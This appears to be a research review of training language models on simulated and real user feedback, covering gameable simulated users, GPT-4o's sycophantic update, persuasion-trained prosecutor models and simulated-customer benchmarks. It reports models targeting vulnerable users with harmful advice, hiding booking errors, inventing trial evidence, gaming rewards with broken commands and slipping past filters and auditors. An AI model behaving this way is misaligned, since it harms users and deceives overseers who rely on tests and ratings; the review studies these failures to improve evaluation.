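At first, the model could raise every simulated user's ratings by harmful means. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy talk, because many people with a gambling problem want help to stop. They therefore divided the users into "gameable" and "non-gameable" groups. The notes on the users described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as more independent. The rating instructions also differed, so that a gameable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending, while a non-gameable one wanted it to advise against it.

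Even when only 2% of the simulated users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A similar model, trained with 10% gameable users, responded to a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. It told him to take a small hit if the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but suggested exercise or meditation if they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

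The other 98% of users don't prevent this, even though they dislike harmful replies and the reward is an average over everyone. An example with invented ratings shows why.

| What the model does | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

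During training, the model's replies vary by chance. An encouraging reply earns a high rating from a gameable user and a low rating from anyone else. Because the two groups have different notes, training can make such replies more likely for users with notes like the gameable users' and less likely for the rest. If the gameable group is smaller, the model gets those high ratings less often, but they still make encouraging replies to gameable users more likely.

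The size of the group matters more when the model can't easily tell which users are gameable. Let *q* be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the model can see. With the ratings in the table, encouragement gets an average rating of 9*q* + 2(1 − *q*) and good advice gets 4*q* + 8(1 − *q*), so encouragement is rated higher only when *q* is above 6/11, or about 55%. If the notes identify gameable users perfectly, *q* is 100% for them however rare they are. But suppose 2% of all users are gameable, and the warning sign appears in 90% of them and 5% of the others. A user with the sign is then gameable only about 27% of the time, and good advice gets the higher average rating. If only 1% of the others show the sign, the figure rises to about 65% and encouragement gets the higher rating, although about a third of the people who receive it are not gameable.

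Clear labels therefore made the 2% result easier to obtain, but the labels didn't need to mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target gameable users faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made it more careful. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, and the model could distinguish them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

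Ordinary tests can easily miss such a model. If 2% of users are gameable and the model harms all of them and nobody else, a random sample of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of containing no harmful reply. A standard test may include no gameable users at all. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, which is flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests used quiz questions with the user's guess attached, and requests for feedback on poems or arguments. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original, and even models trained only on gameable users often scored no worse.

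### Safety training and filters

The researchers first tried mixing existing safety examples into every round, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, but it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. One version of the filter used a yes-or-no question, another a long list of principles, and a third a five-point scale of harm. A fourth turned the rejected replies into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. In booking and action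 advice, the filter often missed subtle steering.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking. For the trip to Bali, it planned to suggest other dates or destinations. This is arguably harder to detect, because a traveller with a false confirmation will eventually discover that there is no ticket, while one who has given up the trip may never learn about the error. The filter did not prevent this behaviour, although it had access to the failed search and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

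### How much the researchers built in

Williams and colleagues wrote the preferences that the model learned to exploit. In the instructions for rating replies, they wrote that gameable users want approval, that political users prefer agreement, and that people booking tickets don't like errors. In the assistant's own instructions, they wrote that users won't know about an error unless it tells them. They acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic, especially the good experiences after harmful actions. But nobody instructed the model to treat two groups differently or to discourage people from travelling. The experiment is good evidence of what training can do if such users exist and the model can recognise them. It can't show how many exist, and it involved no real users, partly because testing these models on people could be unethical.

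Gameable users do not always produce a harmful model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings, made half the users gameable, and trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy talk (rank correlation between size and exploitation of −0.84), but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). Presenting the assistant as a therapist and removing differences in the users' writing style made the action-advice results resemble those from therapy talk. Larger models seem to respond better to an obvious reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing a user who wants approval.

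Safety training explains at least part of the protection in therapy conversations, because two models with about 7 billion parameters but no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models. The training method may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, whereas the 2024 experiment selected the best ten of 160 conversations, which makes a rare harmful reply more likely to enter the training data. They also found that harmless features, such as asking the user a question, could raise the rating, so a model could improve its score without doing harm. Their simulated ratings agreed poorly with those of a second language model, so it is uncertain how closely either set resembles human ratings.

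### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

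The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

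*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows theoretically that training on preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring replies. This makes it plausible that ratings contribute to sycophancy, but they may not be the only source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before such training.

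Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded, so it was a poor way to find out whether the model was winning approval in ways that were bad for users.

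The episode confirms that ratings can mislead a developer, but it isn't evidence that the model targeted particular users. The flattery was noticeable enough for OpenAI to act within days. A model that behaved badly with only 2% of users would probably have stayed in use longer.

### Training on real reactions

Meta tested a similar reward on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart (a "Love reaction"). Users gave one to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers then trained three chatbots with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight on hearts, and gave each chatbot at least a million real prompts.

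| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in real hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbots also became more cheerful, and their safety scores fell. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished. Han and colleagues' predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with real hearts across ten earlier models, but none of those models had been trained to get hearts.

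Real users are a better source of reward when they can check the work. A programmer soon notices when the work isn't done, but someone looking for approval of a bad decision may be happy with a reply that gives it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains a coding assistant on how programmers respond to it, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model still learned to exploit the reward. It deliberately sent broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company was discarding examples with broken commands, and it asked unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits. The company found both problems and changed the reward.

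Some evidence on such users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once in a person's life. This doesn't measure how many people are gameable, because someone in a crisis may still dislike bad advice.

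In a separate set of rated conversations, those that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their own values, often with signs of regret. The people who gave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

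Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model scored up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of harm. Choosing the highest-scoring replies neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful ones by much, so the model didn't show the strong bias that the raw ratings suggested.

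## Persuasion trained on a simulated juror, compared with persuasion of real people

An assistant trained on ratings learns what users like, but a persuader can be rewarded for changing what someone believes, whether or not that person enjoys the conversation. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used this reward to train small language models as prosecutors who had to convince a simulated juror. The models became very convincing but also learned to invent evidence in nearly every trial.

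### Trials with a fixed list of evidence

The trials come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records cover 1674 to 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had already turned these records into a game in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They used a language model to split each trial into short items of evidence, such as a constable's statement about where he found a stolen bag.

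Wei and colleagues used 1,121 trials for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutor is a Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and it sees the whole list of evidence. The juror, played by the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sees only the charge and the prosecutor's arguments. There is no defence lawyer. The prosecutor speaks three times, and after each speech the juror states a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is:

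reward = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1 × format score

Here *μ*₀ is the juror's starting probability, *μ*₃ is the probability after the third speech, and the format score encourages the model to lay out its answer correctly. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn juror starts at 0.1 and is told to demand overwhelming proof. The reward does not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the arguments were true, although the prompt tells the prosecutor to be honest.

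The fixed list makes invented evidence measurable, because the prosecutor has no grounds for any fact outside the list and the charge. When a model can argue from anything it knows, a checker often can't tell an obscure fact from a made-up one. Wei and colleagues had a language model, the auditor, look for claims about a specific person, object, document, date or quantity that appeared in neither the list nor the charge. Weak inferences and doubtful cases did not count. Distorting a real item counted separately as misrepresentation, such as saying that a witness identified the defendant inside a shop when the witness only saw a man of similar build near it.

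The auditor also checked for nine other tactics that Wei and colleagues classed as misaligned, including threats, rumours and impersonating an official. One, belief coercion, is telling the juror what to believe, for instance by announcing the correct probability of guilt.

### What the prosecutors learned

With the stubborn juror, 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The juror starts at 0.1, so the trained prosecutors left it about 96% sure of guilt on average. The Old Bailey's records include acquittals, such as that of George Gowens, accused of robbing a woman of a banknote in 1799, so a juror that ends up nearly certain of guilt in almost every trial isn't weighing the evidence well, even though it was told to be stubborn.

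Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training with the stubborn juror, the smaller model invented at least one claim in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials after training with the neutral juror. Misrepresentation and belief coercion also became more common.

In one trial, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the trial records end decades before surveillance video existed. The prosecutor also said that the evidence "now strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%".

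After the courtroom training, both models also invented substantially more claims in two tasks they had not trained on, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with features such as a garage or a quiet location. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient who wants more energy. The buyer and the patient were simulated too, so these results don't show that invented claims persuade real people.

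Some honest tactics were also associated with higher juror belief. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials argued under different prompts, some of which told the prosecutor to use a single tactic. For each tactic, they measured the association between its use and the juror's final belief, after removing average differences between trials, prompts and prosecutor models. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and invented evidence had some of the strongest positive associations, but logical argument and anchoring also had positive ones. Anchoring means using an early piece of information as the reference point for everything after it.

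A prosecutor could therefore earn a good reward honestly, but the reward didn't favor honest tactics. These are correlations, and a speech often uses several tactics at once, so they don't show how much each tactic contributed.

### Lying or failing to notice

A model may invent a claim knowing that it is false, or it may lose track of what the evidence says. To separate these explanations, Wei and colleagues collected claims the model had invented before, halfway through and after training. They asked the model at each of these stages whether each claim was true. In one version, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In another, it returned to the trial just before the speech containing the claim, and a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer for the record.

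Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise as false, presumably because they were cruder. But the trained models accepted more claims as true than the untrained models did when given the same set. They also made more mistakes when back in the role of prosecutor.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the model's inventions are failures to recognize false claims rather than deliberate lies. The version without the courtroom supports this best, because the model has the evidence in front of it and nobody to persuade. The courtroom version is harder to interpret because a model trained to win might knowingly tell the judge that a false claim is true to help the prosecution.

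Wei and colleagues added an exercise in telling real evidence from invented evidence to the training. The models became almost perfect at it but still used nearly as many misaligned tactics as before, which suggests that failure to notice invented evidence was not the main problem.

### Remedies and their cost

Describing the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one, before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on 614 trials argued without forbidden tactics reduced that number further. The examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the largest effect on the smaller model, a reduction of 45.1%.

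After either remedy, the models soon returned to forbidden tactics when they were trained on the juror's belief, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better behaved. In some cases a model's written reasoning showed that it knew which tactics were forbidden, but it still used them in its speech.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden tactic that the auditor found:

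reward = *μ*₃ − *μ*₀ + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics

With the stubborn juror, a forbidden tactic now increases the reward only if it raises the probability of guilt by more than 30 percentage points, and using three cancels the reward from even the largest possible shift. The table shows the changes after 200 steps of this training. Both versions had the list of tactics in the prompt.

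| Training with the penalty | Forbidden tactics, 4B model | Forbidden tactics, 8B model | Belief shift, 4B model | Belief shift, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example trials | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Examples from GPT-5.4-mini first | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The combination of a list, good examples and a penalty gave the best balance, similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in the same trials. But it left the models much less persuasive than training on belief alone with the basic prompt, which had increased the shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one.

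The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because it counts each tactic only once per trial, however often the prosecutor uses it. A prosecutor that has already invented one witness gets no further penalty for inventing a letter and a knife. A penalty for each invented claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues don't report trying one.

### How far to trust the juror

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, counted the forbidden tactics and supplied the penalty. A prosecutor trained with the penalty could therefore have learned to phrase forbidden tactics so that the model did not detect them, and the count would then have fallen even if the prosecutor used them just as often.

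Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them, and with 91% of those on the six most common forbidden tactics. This is some evidence that the auditor is accurate, but the students saw its answers before giving their own. The sample also left out the prosecutors trained on belief alone, which invented six claims per trial. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror instead changed little about how the remedies compared with one another.

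No human juror took part, and people would probably be harder to fool. The simulated juror's prompt warns that the prosecutor may leave evidence out but adds that "the evidence they do reveal is always true", so the juror had instructions to believe the invented surveillance video. It also had no opposing lawyer to point out the invention and no evidence list to check. The experiment shows what a model learns when its audience can't or won't check claims, which is realistic for some advertising but a poor model of a trial.

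Belief coercion, in which the persuader only repeats the claim, may exploit a different weakness in simulated people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with messages such as "This proposition is true". When an ordinary language model played the listener, repetition moved its belief more than GPT-5's arguments did, by an average of 0.076 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments left the listener's belief near 0.03, while repetition moved it to 0.92.

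When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders by their effect on this listener, bare repetition came second, ahead of four advanced models. It came last with a listener whose beliefs a separate program updated by explicit rules. They did not test bare repetition on people, but people seem unlikely to find it more convincing than most advanced models. A prosecutor who announces that guilt is now 90% likely is using a similar tactic, and the simulated juror must give a single number before any reasons. Some of the reward for belief coercion may come from the juror copying the number it has just read.

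The people in the same study also reacted less uniformly than the simulated juror. Of 84 people whose beliefs the researchers tracked during a conversation with GPT-5, 44 barely changed their beliefs. The other 40 shifted by an average of 0.44, mostly early on, and then partly reverted.

A simulated listener can also make a persuader look weaker than it is. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 try to persuade a program to support one of three policies. The program responded only to relevant facts. When o3 had to find out what the program knew and valued, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. With human listeners, o3 did better than the human persuaders, most clearly when it could see what the listener knew and valued. People can respond to rhetoric, which had no effect on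 the program.

### Jurors who reason differently

One way to make a simulated juror less of a single target is to vary how it changes its mind. Cheng and colleagues did this with rules from psychology and economics. One of the rules, Grether's model, extends Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence:

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

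The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. Setting both α and β to 1 gives Bayes' rule. An α below 1 gives too little weight to the juror's starting belief, and a β below 1 gives too little weight to the evidence. Another rule, affine distortion, can place the juror's belief partway between the starting belief and the belief that Bayes' rule gives.

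The table shows an invented case in which a juror starts out 10% sure that the defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is 20 times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if not.

| Juror | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 69% |
| Underweights the starting belief (α = 0.5) | 87% |
| Underweights the evidence (β = 0.5) | 33% |
| Stops halfway between the starting belief and Bayes' rule | 39% |

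Cheng and colleagues trained three small models as prosecutors, once with jurors that all followed Bayes' rule and once with jurors that followed a mixture of five rules. GPT-5-mini played every juror. In tests on a mixture of jurors, the prosecutors trained on the mixture shifted belief further than those trained only on Bayesian jurors, by 12% for the Llama and Qwen models and 2.5% for the Mistral model.

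This is partly to be expected, since these prosecutors were trained on similar jurors. But the Llama and Qwen prosecutors trained on the mixture also did better with purely Bayesian jurors, so they seem to have learned something more general from the variety. The Mistral prosecutor did slightly worse with purely Bayesian jurors.

Cheng and colleagues also built jurors from historical data by fitting Grether's model to the verdicts of 446 Old Bailey sessions. With these jurors, training on the mixture raised the average shift from 0.26 to 0.44 for Llama and from 0.20 to 0.34 for Qwen, but lowered it from 0.42 to 0.39 for Mistral. The comparison covers only belief change, so it doesn't show whether varied jurors make a prosecutor more honest. GPT-5-mini's quirks could also affect every juror in the mixture, whatever rule the juror's prompt contains.

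### Choosing replies by their effect on people

A much larger project used human reactions to make models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

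The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. In later conversations, a persuader model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and this reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This method did not change the persuader, so it is much weaker optimization than the reinforcement learning in the Old Bailey study.

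Choosing replies this way raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points for two of Meta's open Llama models. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose, with the share of accurate claims dropping by 2.22 percentage points for the Llama models. GPT-4o with web search judged the claims, and its accuracy scores for a sample of 198 messages correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

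False claims don't seem to have caused the gain in persuasion. The chosen replies contained more claims of every kind, about one extra per conversation, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones added to persuasion. When they told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. That increase is too small to be a strong test of large-scale invention, but the result suggests that errors are mostly a by-product of making more claims.

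Persuasion can still produce many inaccurate claims as a by-product. The 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis identified as likely to be the most persuasive contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. Multiplying these averages gives between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one. The figures happen to be close to those from the Old Bailey, but these conversations also differed in model and prompt, and an inaccurate claim about politics may be an ordinary mistake.

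Training a model on human data does not necessarily make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on persuasive arguments, and then on pairs in which one argument had changed people's ratings more than the other. They tested the resulting texts on 835 Americans. Training on the arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with an earlier version of the model, and training on the pairs added 0.03.

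In the British experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning on successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion, but choosing between replies increased it. The two projects differ in many ways. Dalmiere and colleagues used written texts rather than conversations, and they first trained their model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to persuade.

Results from people thus support part of the simulated juror result, that selecting for changes in belief can make a model more persuasive and less accurate. The reward model reduced accuracy far less than the Old Bailey trials did, but either gentler selection or more sceptical listeners could explain the difference. There are no comparable results from people showing that invented evidence or belief coercion is what persuades. Testing that would require showing people the prosecutors' speeches, ideally with a defence lawyer's replies.

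### Changing a mind and getting a signature

Both the juror's probability and the agreement scale measure what someone says they believe. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did. In two experiments with 17,950 responses, language models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a petition website.

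Persuasion raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. In the first experiment, people also gave an average of 8 pence more from their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These estimates are rough. With only eight strategies, the true correlation in the second experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and all eight had fairly similar effects on signing.

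Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting petition signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies gained 23.7 points. A developer who chose a strategy by its effect on attitudes could therefore easily pick the wrong one for a petition drive.

The participants were paid to have the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort, so the effects may be smaller for people who can ignore the message or for actions that take more effort. Beliefs stated right after a conversation also may not last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

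A reward based on stated belief also gives a persuader little incentive to get people who already agree to act. In the petition experiments, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. A supporter whose belief starts at 0.95 can add at most 0.05 to the persuader's reward, even if the conversation gets them to sign.

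## Simulated customers in customer-service tests, compared with real people

Developers also use simulated people to test models after training. A company that wants to compare two customer-service assistants needs customers who bring the same problems to both, and a language model can play as many of these customers as the company likes. Such a test is also easy to check against people, because a person can replace the simulator while the problems, the shop and the scoring stay the same. Two research groups did this in 2026, so researchers know more about the gap between simulated and real customers than about the gap between simulated and real jurors.

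### An order for a desk lamp

Both groups used τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a popular 2024 test with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. One language model plays the customer, and another, called the agent, is the customer-service assistant being tested.

In one shop task, the customer's instructions describe Aarav Anderson of Philadelphia, who is reluctant to share information. He has ordered a desk lamp and wants to change it for the cheapest one available, with the price difference going to a gift card. He also wants to know how much he'll get back. The agent can't see these instructions. It has a policy document and tools that read and change the shop's database.

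The policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, so the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. It then has to find the order, pick the cheapest lamp in stock, work out the refund, get the customer's agreement and make the change. Afterwards, a program compares the final database with the one correct result and searches the agent's replies for the information the customer wanted. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise.

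The customer's opinion doesn't count towards the score, but the customer's behaviour can affect the score. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) prints several versions of the Anderson conversation. A person playing the role asked why the agent needed his details and then supplied them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details immediately. MIMESIS-9B, a fine-tuned simulator, kept refusing and eventually asked for a transfer. An agent that follows the policy can't change the order for that customer, so it fails the task without making a mistake.

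A simulated customer can also forget a request or ask for the wrong thing. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's average score moved from 0.644 to 0.796. Simulated customers rarely strayed from the assigned goal, but when they did, the agent's success rate was about 52 percentage points lower on average. The most common fault, giving away information too early, was associated with a drop of only about 4 points, and in many comparisons the agent did better when it happened.

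A plausible agent score is therefore poor evidence that the simulator is good. On the benchmark's telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer, although the two models differed widely in how well they followed their instructions.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator affects results on τ-bench's shop tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o. It succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, with results in between when GPT-4o or Kimi K2 Thinking played the customer. A nine-point difference could easily decide which of two agents looks better if their developers tested them with different simulators.

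The researchers then chose 18 of the 115 tasks for a test with people. They ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by number of successes, from zero to five. They took three tasks from each level. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each worked through four tasks by chatting with the GPT-4o agent.

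The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the American participants' tasks. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks is 50% by design, so the simulator overestimated success by only about five points on average. The 45.2% is not comparable with the 67% to 76% above, because the 18 tasks include a larger share of hard ones.

An average can hide larger errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore computed a calibration error, which compares people and simulated customers at each level of difficulty:

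calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ · |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|, summed over the levels *i*

Here *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the agent's success rates at level *i* with people and with simulated customers, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The next table gives an invented example.

| Level | Share of conversations | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
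| Hard | 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 6 |

The average success rate is 50% with both simulated and real customers, but the calibration error is 12 points. A developer using this simulator would put too much work into the hard tasks and too little into the easy ones.

For the American participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

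The results also differed between groups of people. In the United States, the researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English in three age bands. In the other countries, they recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
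| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the speakers of African American English. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American English and 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other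 differences between the two groups, and it doesn't identify which phrases led to the agent's errors.

Small differences in the table may not mean much. Most groups had about 40 people, which gives about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a calibration error of about five points even for a perfect simulator. The oldest group of African American English speakers had only 22 people. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the gap between the two American dialects is too large and consistent to dismiss as chance.

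For speakers of African American English, about half of the calibration error comes from their lower overall success rate, which at 39.4% was more than ten points below the simulated customer's 50%. The Indian participants' average was within four points of the simulated one, so most of their error must come from succeeding and failing on different tasks from the simulated customer.

All of these groups were compared with the same simulated customer, who had no particular age, dialect or country. The study shows which groups a default simulator resembles, but not whether adding a persona would help. One reason to doubt that it would is Chen's finding, cited in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), that simulated customers understate the differences between real groups.

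Conversations with real people and with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated failures but in only 24% of the failures with real people, where the customer was usually at fault. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and learn little about how it copes with a confused customer.

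### Four kinds of behaviour and one index

Two months later, Zhou and colleagues published a larger comparison. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then they gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. They compared four kinds of behaviour:

- Communication style includes message length, politeness and how much the length varies.
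- Information pattern covers how many details, such as order numbers, the customer gives and how early.
- Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

For each feature, they scored the similarity between the simulator's average *M* and the human average *H*:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

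For example, 15.3% of the human messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's contained a polite expression, which gives a similarity of 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48 out of 100. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of the human messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of about 7.

In the printed conversations, people gave shorter replies than GPT-4o did when it played the customer. Asked for a name and ZIP code, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and apologised for not remembering the order number. When the agent in an airline task had trouble finding the right booking, the person replied "No" and, twice, "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and suggested where to start.

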